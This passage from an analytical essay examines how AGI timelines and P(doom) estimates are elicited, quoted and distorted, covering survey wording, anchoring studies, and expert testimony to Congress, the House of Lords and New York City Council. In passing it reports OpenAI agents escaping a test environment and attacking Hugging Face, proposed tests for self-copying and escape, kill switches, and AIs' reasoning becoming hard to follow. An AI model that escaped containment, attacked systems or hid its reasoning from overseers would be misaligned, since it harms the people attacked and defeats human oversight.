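The form of the answer matters nearly as much. Half the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied a number of years for each. The other half received three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and supplied the probabilities. In 2023 the group that supplied years gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2040, while the group that supplied probabilities gave it an even chance by 2057. Because respondents were assigned at random, a difference in knowledge is unlikely to explain the gap. The published date of 2047 combines the answers from both ways of asking.

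The date also depends on who is asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of volunteer forecasters, most with a few years' experience in AI. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence, defined in almost the same words, by 2030.

### AGI in 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 date holds only if most of its panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. A reader who drops that condition brings the forecast forward. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches:

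0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625

The experts' conditional forecast is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Linear interpolation puts it at 62.5% in about 2057. Since the experts gave the condition an 80% chance, their unconditional forecast reaches 50% in that year, about seven years later than the headline date. The superforecasters also gave the condition an 80% chance, so their median year of 2047 needs the same correction.

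"AGI in 2050" also leaves out that 2050 is when most panellists are forecast to agree that AGI exists. A system could meet the definition for some time before most of them accepted that it did, so AGI could arrive earlier than the agreement, by an amount nobody can calculate.

The panel's definition of AGI is demanding, with a 90th-percentile test and a limit on cost. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian account of the poll, reports that 22.3% said AGI already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The forecasts from the institute's panel implied only about a 20% chance by 2039. The poll was small and its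 sample was different, but its looser definition is the most obvious reason for such a large gap.

The Forecasting Research Institute's own summary contains two definitions of AGI. A note to the article describes AGI as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person is harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile, and the note doesn't mention cost. A civil servant who copied the definition in the note instead of the one in the main text would brief a minister on a different event.

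The institute has corrected its wording before. It first reported a 23% chance of a "rapid" AI scenario by 2030. A critic commenting on *Introducing LEAP*, the online announcement of the panel, pointed out that nobody had asked the experts for that probability. They had estimated what share of panellists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched events. An expert who was certain that the share would be 23% would put the chance of a majority choosing "rapid" at zero. The institute changed the text to match the question.

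Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) similarly objects that the institute's blog post on an earlier survey left out nuance that was in the institute's full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest.

Only a few of these forecasts can be checked against outcomes so far. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal at the 2025 mathematics olympiad did so in an earlier tournament, which the institute began in 2022. The present panel started in 2025. In the survey that opened on 20 April 2026, its members forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The starting point was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the research organisation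 METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The panel's forecast was for December, so it may still turn out to be right, but AI had made most of the predicted progress in under three weeks. Both cases suggest that these forecasters underestimate how fast AI improves on tests, which is a reason to take the earlier part of their AGI range seriously. The cases don't show how many years to subtract from 2050, because a system can do well on software tasks and still fail in many occupations or cost too much.

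### P(doom) as a number to quote

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It made front pages in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects the figures that others then gave. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, gave more than 10% for extinction within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

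It is tempting to put 10, 50 and 70 in order of pessimism, but they are probabilities of different things. Williams might give a much lower figure if he expected governments to act, and Irving may have been thinking of the whole future. One of Hanania's readers makes a related point about the surveys, that some of the optimists may be counting on governments to restrict AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks a safety law is equally likely to pass or fail, and puts the risk at 2% with the law and 18% without it. The overall figure is:

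0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 18% = 10%

The public hears "10%", but a legislator deciding how to vote needs to know that the forecast is 2% if the law passes and 18% if it doesn't. Using a low P(doom) to argue against the law would be a mistake if the forecaster had assumed the law would pass.

Small changes of date matter as well. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) has a summary in which researchers at Anthropic estimate more than a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity "this decade". In the article itself, it is Hubinger who gives the figure, and he says "within the next decade". If the danger were constant from year to year, a 10% risk over ten years would mean a risk over the four or so years to the end of 2030 of about:

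1 − 0.9^0.4 = 0.04

So the summary more than doubled the risk that he had given for those years, at least on that assumption.

The audience's own figures depend just as much on who answers and what they have read. Organisers of a public event at Harvard asked an adapted version of the AI Impacts question, which added that AI development would be "unimpeded". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. The difference can't be attributed to the extra word, because the audience had also chosen to attend, picked from bands instead of typing a number, and answered more than two years after the researchers.

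Kauk put the general AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Their median P(doom) was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks they are probably repeating published figures. An official who gets about 10% from each of three chatbots might take that as confirmation of the survey, when the models may only be repeating it.

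### Whether a quoted number pulls judgement

Anchoring is the tendency for people's judgements to shift toward a number they saw first. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the standard demonstration in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. The 55-point difference between the anchors produced a 20-point difference between the estimates, about 36% as large. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

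Experts' judgments can also be swayed by a number they have just seen. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987), in *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, had estate agents visit a house, read a booklet with an asking price that the researchers varied, and then value the house. Kahneman later calculated that 41% of the difference in asking price carried over into the agents' valuations, compared with 48% for business students. The agents denied that the price had influenced them. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack (2006), in *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences*, had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before they considered a shoplifting case. Those who rolled a 9 gave an average sentence of eight months, compared with five months for those who rolled a 3.

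Anchoring has replicated well. For *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Richard Klein and colleagues repeated 13 psychological findings with 36 groups of participants, totaling more than 6,000 people. Anchoring effects were among the strongest, and they were larger than in the original study. The evidence is weaker for numbers that people merely see. In most of the reliable experiments, people compare the anchor with the quantity before estimating it, which someone scrolling past a headline doesn't do.

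These experiments show that an arbitrary number can shift a professional's estimate, and an official asked "Do you think it's more or less than 10%?" is in much the same position as the people watching the wheel. Applying this to AI policy is still an inference. The experiments don't show that the 5% headline influenced any minister, or that a law would have been different if the figure had been 1%. Showing that would take an experiment in which officials were randomly assigned to see different figures, or at least a record of what they believed before and after seeing the figure.

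An official who moves towards 5% after reading a survey of 1,321 researchers may be learning, because the survey carries some information about AI. In the anchoring experiment, by contrast, any movement towards the number on the wheel of fortune was an error, since the wheel had no connection to the United Nations. The official would be wrong to move too far, or to fail to move back on finding out how weak the evidence is.

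It is hard to tell whether a published figure has influenced an expert's estimate or the expert already held that view. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, told the BBC a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", although he added that nobody knows how to estimate it. He was judging a figure already in circulation, as people do in the experiments. But he had been giving figures of 10% or more for some time, so the number in the news may not have affected his answer.

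An adviser can guard against anchoring by writing down the minister's own estimate before showing any figure. When two credible figures exist, the adviser should show them together.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The way a survey asks for a tiny probability can change the answer by far more than any anchor in those experiments. According to AI Impacts, the Forecasting Research Institute compared two ways of asking about extinction. One group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their extinction probabilities were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

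People tend to type whole numbers into a percentage box. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny can type 0, which sounds too certain, or 1, which may be thousands of times too high. In a "1 in X" box, that person can type a million as easily as a hundred. But the institute's lightning example also gave people a very low anchor, so the comparison can't show whether the format or the example caused the difference in answers. It also can't show which group's answers were closer to the truth.

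Grace doubts that the finding undermines her survey. She argues that a person who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see why they would enter 5%. She also points out that people who have thought a great deal about advanced AI give answers that are similar to or slightly higher than those of people who haven't. If the low figures were the more considered ones, people who had thought more should give them more often. Her first argument is stronger. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to spend a lot of time thinking about it, so the second comparison may only reflect who takes an interest in the subject.

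For a briefing, it makes sense to collect estimates in both formats whenever the answer could fall below 1%. If the two results fall on opposite sides of the level at which a minister would act, the minister should know that the survey can't settle whether the probability is above that level.

### Belief and plausibility instead of one probability

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology think forecasters shouldn't be asked for a single P(doom), because a probability suits randomness and most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes from ignorance. They propose giving two numbers instead. "Belief" is how strongly the evidence supports a claim, and "plausibility" is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it.

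They explain this with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank.

Belief in a star = 1/6, because one side of the six certainly has a star  
Plausibility of a star = 1 − 2/6 = 4/6, because two sides certainly don't  
Probability of a star = 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star

The 1/3 depends on an assumption that the other two numbers don't need, which is that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones:

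1/6 + 3/6 × 1/3 = 1/3

If you assume instead that each hidden side is equally likely to be starred or blank, the answer is:

1/6 + 3/6 × 1/2 = 5/12, or about 42%

The die is the same in both calculations. Belief and plausibility don't depend on a guess about the hidden sides, and the gap between them, 3/6, is the share of the die that you haven't seen. If you turn over one more side and find a star, belief rises to 2/6. If you find a blank, plausibility falls to 3/6. Either way the gap shrinks to 2/6, so the two numbers also show how much you could learn by looking at the hidden sides.

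The method has serious weaknesses as a replacement for P(doom). Everybody knows the die has six sides, but nobody can list all the ways AI development could go. Somebody also has to decide what counts as evidence and how much of the question it covers, and that decision is as subjective as a probability. For an unprecedented event, the result may be a belief near 0 and a plausibility near 1, from which a minister would learn little except that experts don't know.

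Belief and plausibility also don't settle what to do. If a precaution is worth taking above a probability of 10%, a star on the die meets the threshold on both numbers. If the threshold is 50%, the star meets it on plausibility but not on belief. A cautious official can then act on plausibility and a sceptical one on belief, so they still disagree, but now about which number to use.

Combining experts' judgments is harder still. The best-known method, Dempster's rule, keeps only the outcomes that the experts' evidence has in common. Suppose one expert assigns 99% to "no catastrophe" and 1% to "disempowerment", while another assigns 99% to "extinction" and 1% to "disempowerment". The only outcome they share is disempowerment, with a weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule scales that up to 100%, giving certainty to an outcome that both experts thought very unlikely. The computer scientist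 Lotfi Zadeh raised this objection with an example of two doctors. Other rules avoid this result, but an analyst has to choose among them. Surveys of AI researchers contain this kind of conflict.

CSET advises policymakers who hear a risk estimate to ask two more questions, neither of which requires the mathematics: how strong is the evidence that the event will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? For a 10% chance that people lose control of AI, the evidence in favour would include the OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment in July 2026 and attacked the company Hugging Face. The evidence against is harder to name, since the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about systems that nobody has built. An official who gets those answers knows that the 10% could change a lot, and can ask which tests would change it.

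## Expert testimony to legislatures on AI timelines and catastrophe, 2023 to 2026

Legislators can question forecasters in person and on the record. Between 2023 and 2026, company leaders, academics and people who had quit AI companies testified to committees of the US Congress, the British House of Lords and the New York City Council. Where both the written statement and the transcript survive, readers can compare what a witness wrote, what they said aloud, and what members and reporters then repeated.

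### May 2023: "quite wrong"

On 16 May 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard testimony from Sam Altman of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for his criticism of current AI. The transcript is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

The chair, Richard Blumenthal, raised extinction by quoting Altman's view that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He added that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare. Altman answered about jobs. Marcus then pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. Altman replied that he feared the industry would cause significant harm to the world, and added that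 "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". His warning describes how bad a failure could be but gives no probability. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 0.1% could say it as honestly as someone who puts it at 50%. Others remembered the line but changed its wording. Senator Richard Durbin soon quoted it without the "if", as "things can go quite wrong". Two months later, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the same subcommittee that Altman had said "terribly wrong".

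Altman was no clearer about timing. When he argued for licensing powerful systems, he said the road to AGI "may take a long time". Near the end he said more capable systems were "maybe not super far" away. Blumenthal, who had also talked to him privately, agreed that the danger might be closer than many people appreciated. Marcus then told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was physically apparent to anyone sitting beside him. Marcus may have been right, but Altman's sincerity didn't show how probable the danger was. The avian flu survey of 2005 suggests that listeners can treat sincerity as a guide to probability.

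Marcus said nobody knew whether the effect on jobs would take ten years or a hundred, then put AGI at "maybe let's say it's 50 years". He thought AI with a much greater ability to improve itself than current systems have might come in two years or in twenty. Montgomery gave no date. She called AI "just a tool" and said the systems were within human control.

Near the end of the hearing, Marcus remarked that they had hardly talked about long-term risk. Senator Josh Hawley then listed the harms of AI as lost jobs, invaded privacy, manipulated behaviour, manipulated opinions and damaged elections, and asked whether he had missed anything. His list did not include extinction or loss of control. His office's press release, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), led with elections and company liability.

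### July 2023: "two to three years"

At the subcommittee's hearing on 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that his company had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. He said that current systems could fill in some of the steps that textbooks leave out, though incompletely and unreliably. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023), he forecast a "substantial risk" that systems would be able to fill in all of them in two to three years, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

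He called this a straightforward extrapolation. The power of an AI system, he wrote, is roughly the number of chips used to train it, times their speed, times the efficiency of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling every year. Multiplying the slowest and the fastest rates gives:

Slowest: 2 × 1.4 × 2 ≈ 5.7 times a year, or about 32 times in two years  
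Fastest: 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 times a year, or 8,000 times in three years

That range is very wide, and a senator could not use any figure in it to work out when a model will be able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. Amodei relied on Anthropic's judgement of how fast the gaps were closing to estimate that date. He offered the details to any senator who wanted a private briefing.

He left out the condition about guardrails when he spoke. The rest of the forecast appears almost word for word in the transcript, which the Senate Judiciary Committee published with the subtitle *Principles for Regulation*. The five-minute limit doesn't explain the omission well, because those ten words take about four seconds to say. He may have thought the condition was obvious, since he went on to describe Anthropic's safeguards and ask for laws. But the condition was the part of the forecast that showed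 senators they could change the outcome.

Blumenthal had already restated the forecast in his opening remarks, and reporters did so afterwards. The table compares his version with those in IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*, Fox News and The Washington Times (2023).

| Version | Time frame | Claim | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, in writing | 2–3 years | A "substantial risk" that AI can supply every missing step | If safeguards are not put in place |
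| Amodei, aloud | 2–3 years | The same | None |
| Blumenthal | 2 years, and "it may be shorter" | "We see" some of the most severe biological dangers | None |
| IBJ | "As little as two years" | AI could be used to create dangerous viruses | None |
| Fox News | "Just a few years away" | AI could give bad actors the capacity to attack | None |
| The Washington Times | "Not-too-distant future" | AI "will fuel the proliferation of bioweapons" | None |

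If the reporters worked from the speech, they can't be blamed for omitting the condition. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, an advocacy group's selection of quotations, also left it out because it quoted the spoken sentence accurately. But a reporter introduced the change from "substantial risk" to "will". TRT World's headline *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI that could cause human extinction* (2023) combined two of Amodei's categories. He had listed biological weapons among the medium-term risks and discussed threats to humanity as a whole separately, under long-term risks, which he did not date.

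Bengio told the senators that he and other leading researchers had revised their estimates of when AI would reach human-level intelligence. They had thought it was decades or even centuries away, and now believed it "could be within a few years or decades". He then focused on the shorter period, "say, 5 years", and explained that it left too little time to prepare. That is a sound reason to plan for the early end of the range, as long as listeners remember that the range extends to decades. Bloomberg News' *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) attributed to Amodei a warning that AI was much closer than anticipated to overtaking human intelligence, but this is nearer to Bengio's opening statement than to anything in Amodei's.

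The third witness, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, said in his opening statement only that many researchers saw AGI on the horizon. Blumenthal nevertheless told the panel that "all of you" had described a time horizon that would have been unimaginable a few years earlier. Russell's written testimony recounted how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, and Blumenthal cited this as one of many cases in which people had wrongly set limits on human ingenuity. The story is a fair warning against confident denial, but Blumenthal counted only the sceptics who were wrong and left out technologies that arrived late or never, which would support the sceptics.

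The senators' own accounts of the hearing gave other subjects more prominence. *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, from Senator Blumenthal's office, opened with his warning to beware of AI and went on to election security. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Senator Hawley's office, emphasized supply chains, offshored jobs and Big Tech's stakes in AI companies.

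### Forecasts from insiders, 2023 to 2025

In December 2023 Senate leaders devoted one session of their AI Insight Forum, a series of closed meetings, to catastrophic risk. Participants submitted written statements, but there is no public transcript, so outsiders can't check how senators questioned the forecasts or what they concluded from them.

The Judiciary subcommittee held another public hearing on the subject in September 2024, with four witnesses who had worked in or with the industry. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that many people inside the leading companies thought they might build AGI in ten or twenty years, and that some thought it could be one to three years away. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, said that AGI could come in as little as three years. David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, and Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, also testified.

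Toner's version was more useful to a legislator because it showed that insiders disagreed, though not how many held each view. "As little as" gives only the early end of a range, so Saunders's statement could have come from someone who gave AGI a 5% chance by 2027 or from someone who gave it 50%.

In June 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the House select committee on China that his company expected truly transformative technology around the end of 2026, only eighteen months away. He didn't hedge with "could" or "as little as", but "transformative" is vague enough that people will be able to argue about whether it has happened. Anthropic stood to gain from policies that his forecast supported, though making a forecast that could so easily embarrass him is some evidence that he meant it.

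### Numbers and deadlines in 2026

A House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI and American power in April 2026. The Associated Press reports that Representative Eli Crane asked whether anyone on the panel believed "in any way" that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told the lawmakers, "I don't think it's going to kill us," and urged them to fund safety research seriously.

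Crane asked whether destruction was possible, and Atkinson said what he expected. An expert who put the chance of extinction at 10% could truthfully have said yes to Crane and also given Atkinson's answer. Atkinson may think the risk is far below 10%, but we can't tell from his answer. Crane would have learned more by asking each panellist for a number.

In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton gave members of Congress a closed-door briefing. He said the time left to legislate was "maybe a year, but not much more than a year", according to NDTV Profit (2026), citing an NBC News report. He added that predictions of the time until superintelligence had fallen from thirty or fifty years to ten or twenty, and that many researchers now said only a few years.

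Hinton's "maybe a year" is a deadline for legislators, so it depends on how long laws take to work as well as on how fast AI improves. It also can't be checked, because if Congress does nothing and 2028 passes quietly, he can say that the chance to act has gone and the harm is still coming. He is right that predicted timelines have shortened, but the newest survey of AI researchers still gave an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The survey's answers were nearly two years old when he spoke, and superintelligence should come later than that milestone. The "a lot of the researchers" he referred to may have been a vocal minority.

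Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who runs the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 with Paul Ohm, a law professor, and Chris Painter of METR. In his five-minute statement, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he said that AI companies were starting to train AIs to do the whole process of AI research. He and his team thought this "could happen any year now", and his own guess was "about 50% chance by end of 2028".

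This was a much better forecast than senators had heard in 2023. It named an event, a date and a probability, and it separated his own guess from his team's view. A legislator can also use it. If the chance of automation were the same in each year, an even chance over the 2.25 years to the end of 2028 would mean a chance in the first year of:

1 − 0.5^(1/2.25) ≈ 0.27

A law that took a year to pass would then come too late about a quarter of the time. The true chance in the first year is probably lower, since the chance should rise as the systems improve.

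Kokotajlo recommended that companies cut the share of their computing power that goes to AI research and development from around half to, for example, 10%, which he expected to slow the race significantly. His 50% figure therefore presumably assumes that no company does this, but he didn't state that condition or give a figure for a world in which companies make the cut. He has also changed his dates more than once, and he gave only the current one in his statement.

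Five days later he testified under subpoena to the New York City Council, which was considering a package of AI bills. All 51 members sat as one committee for the first time since 2022. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, also appeared under subpoena. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic the month before the hearing, appeared voluntarily. Gioino (2026) covered the hearing for Fortune in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*.

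Coxon told the council that "on the current path" he thought people were "more likely than not" to lose control of AI, and that this "could end in human extinction". The headline reported the probability but left out the condition "on the current path". Coxon gave no probability that losing control would lead to extinction. If the chance of losing control is 55% and the chance that this leads to extinction is 10%, the overall chance of extinction is 5.5%, about what the median researcher told AI Impacts in 2023. If the chance that losing control leads to extinction is 80% instead, the overall chance is 44%.

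Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". He may agree with Coxon despite seeming more optimistic. If Turner thought a takeover 55% likely on the current path, gave that path a 60% chance of continuing, and saw no danger otherwise, his overall figure would be 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33. Council members could have settled this by asking him what he assumed about regulation. According to Fortune's summary, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google couldn't say how big the risk was, so the council had estimates from people who had left the industry but none from these companies.

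### What the format does to a forecast

Senators in the 2023 hearings had seven minutes each for questions and answers together, and they cut witnesses off to get through their lists. Senator Lindsey Graham asked Altman how AI could change warfare and gave him one minute. In the May hearing he also pressed Montgomery on whether the country needed an AI agency. She began to say she had "some nuances", but he interrupted until she said she didn't think so. Her answer changed later that morning when Senator Cory Booker put the question differently. He described how several agencies regulate cars, then asked whether she could imagine the need for a nimble agency to monitor AI, and she said, "Oh, absolutely."

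The exchange was about policy, but yes-or-no questions distort probabilities more, because neither "yes" nor "no" to "Will AI kill us?" conveys a 5% chance. Senator John Kennedy avoided the problem in May 2023 by asking witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone, and then to name two or three reforms. He got specific answers, including Altman's proposals for licences, independent audits and tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. Kennedy didn't need a probability to get these proposals, though he would need one to decide how much the reforms were worth.

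The choice of witnesses matters as much as the questions. In Congress the majority party on a committee invites most of them, and the minority usually gets at least one. Even when the parties cooperate, as Blumenthal and Hawley did, a panel can lean one way. All three witnesses in July 2023 had signed the same public statement about the most extreme risks of AI, as Amodei's written testimony mentions. In the newest AI Impacts survey a quarter of researchers put the risk of extinction or a comparable disaster at 1% or lower. The chance that three researchers drawn at random would include at least one of them is:

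1 − 0.75³ ≈ 0.58

A senator who heard three worried experts agree learned little about how common that worry was among experts. The subject was how to regulate dangers, and nobody had promised senators a representative sample.

Committee members can get around the time limits of a hearing by sending witnesses written questions afterward. The May 2023 record includes questions to Altman from Durbin, Blumenthal, Kennedy and Thom Tillis. Committees could use a standard written question to ask every witness who makes a forecast to specify the event, the date, the probability and what they assume governments will do. The answers would go into the record, where a later committee could find them.

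### Which time frames have come due

Most of the dates are still ahead.

| Forecast | Window closes | Position in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023: no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months | November 2023 | Closed; a statement of plans, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| Marcus, May 2023: much more self-improving AI in 2 years or 20 | May 2025 to May 2043 | Open |
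| Amodei, July 2023: substantial risk that AI can supply the missing steps for a biological weapon, without safeguards | July 2025 to July 2026 | Closed |
| Clark, June 2025: transformative technology | End of 2026 | Open for under three months |
| Saunders, September 2024: AGI in as little as three years | September 2027 | Open, and a later date would not refute it |
| Hinton, September 2026: maybe a year to act | About September 2027 | No event to check |
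| Bengio, July 2023: human-level AI, on the shorter of his time frames | July 2028 | Open |
| Kokotajlo, September 2026: even chance of automated AI research | End of 2028 | Open |

Of the forecasts whose deadlines have passed, Amodei's is the most important, and it held up fairly well. In May 2025, 22 months after he testified, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. That is close to what he forecast, though the judgement came from his own company, which did not find that the model could do this. No large-scale biological attack of the kind he feared is publicly known, but he had forecast the capability rather than an attack. Blumenthal's version, that people would "see" the dangers within two years, looks worse if he meant attacks.

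Nobody can calculate a Brier score for Amodei's forecast because "substantial risk", like the "serious possibility" of an invasion of Yugoslavia, doesn't specify a probability. The forecast also applied only if nobody added safeguards, and companies did add them. When a forecaster persuades people to prevent a danger, the forecast often can't be scored.

His ordering of the risks was less accurate. He had put the difficulty of controlling autonomous systems in the long term, beyond the next two to three years. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, just as the three years ended. The attack was far less severe than the most extreme long-term risks he described, but it belongs in the same category. At the same hearing, Russell had asked for a kill switch that operators would have to use if a system broke into other computers. He did not say when this might happen, and the coverage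 includes no forecast from him about it.

Marcus's range was so wide that almost nothing could contradict it, but the evidence favours the early end. Kokotajlo told senators that AIs now write almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and Hinton told reporters that AI was designing better AI. Neither claimed that AI already does all the work of building AI without human help.

Legislators rarely have reason to revisit earlier forecasts. Hawley was the ranking member in July 2023, when Amodei gave his forecast of two to three years, and chaired the September 2026 hearing at which Kokotajlo gave his 50% forecast. He was well placed to ask how the first forecast had turned out before weighing the second. Witnesses will naturally remember their predictions that came true. Kokotajlo mentioned one of his own that he said was coming true, that researchers would lose the ability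 to follow an AI's reasoning by reading its chain of thought.

### A committee that made its own forecast

Witnesses to an inquiry by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee disagreed about whether AI threatened human existence. In its February 2024 report, *Large language models and generative AI*, the committee gave its own judgement that it was "almost certain" that existential risks would not materialise within three years and "highly likely" that they would not within the next decade. It concluded that ministers should monitor these risks without being distracted from more immediate dangers.

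The committee's judgement is more useful to a minister than a stack of transcripts because it gives dates and a likelihood for each. But on the British intelligence yardstick, "highly likely" means about 80–90%, so calling it "highly likely" that there would be no existential catastrophe by 2034 allowed a 10–20% chance of one. That is higher than the median AI researcher's estimate with no time limit. The peers almost certainly meant something much smaller, but they chose a phrase that sounds strong in conversation. For an event this serious, they needed a number or a phrase for the very low end of the scale. The judgement also doesn't show how the witnesses divided, so a minister can't see how much it would change if the committee had believed the other side.

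The three-year half of the forecast ends in February 2027. A select committee has no duty to revisit an inquiry's forecasts after the inquiry finishes, and its members change. In the May 2023 hearing, Senator Chris Coons suggested looking to the IPCC, the climate panel, which had given governments a shared understanding of what was happening even when they disagreed about what to do. He asked Marcus which international body could do the same for AI. Marcus named the United Nations, UNESCO and the OECD as possible participants and said he wasn't qualified to choose the model.

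## How the International AI Safety Reports and the UN panel present disagreement

Governments have since set up two bodies of the kind Coons asked about. At an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, they commissioned a scientific report on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, who had testified alongside Amodei that July, became its chair, and his teams have written three editions. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to SpaceDaily, the panel aims to be for AI what the IPCC is for global warming.

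The International AI Safety Reports and the UN panel mostly summarise other people's research. Where that research is thin and experts disagree, what a minister learns depends on how the summary describes the disagreement.

### Who writes the reports and who can object

Bengio led 75 experts on the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), and 96 on the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). More than 100 people contributed to the second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The UN panel's 40 members published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) on 1 July 2026.

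| | Interim, May 2024 | First full, January 2025 | Second, February 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned by | Governments at Bletchley Park | The same | The same | UN General Assembly |
| Role of governments | 30 countries, the EU and the UN nominated advisers | 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated advisers | 29 countries and the same three bodies nominated advisers | The General Assembly approved the members |
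| Final say on the text | Chair and writers | Chair and writers | Chair and writers | The panel |
| Place for dissent | A section headed "Differing views" | No such section | No such section | No named dissent |

Outside specialists comment on early drafts of the International AI Safety Report. Government nominees, a group of senior researchers, companies and civil society organisations then comment on a full draft, and the writers adopt the comments they think appropriate. The nominees give only technical feedback, so no government can veto a sentence. But readers can't see which comments the writers rejected.

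The UN panel works by what it calls "broad consensus". Its members serve in a personal capacity, and none has to endorse every point. They affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed letting a council of governments review the report, to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy, but the panel had full discretion over the content.

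The UN panel's mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus, yet a reader can't tell whether all 40 members agree with a given sentence or only 25. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee faced a similar problem after the Iraq war and now records dissent in the paper itself. The interim edition of the International AI Safety Report came closest to this, with a page of differing views near the end.

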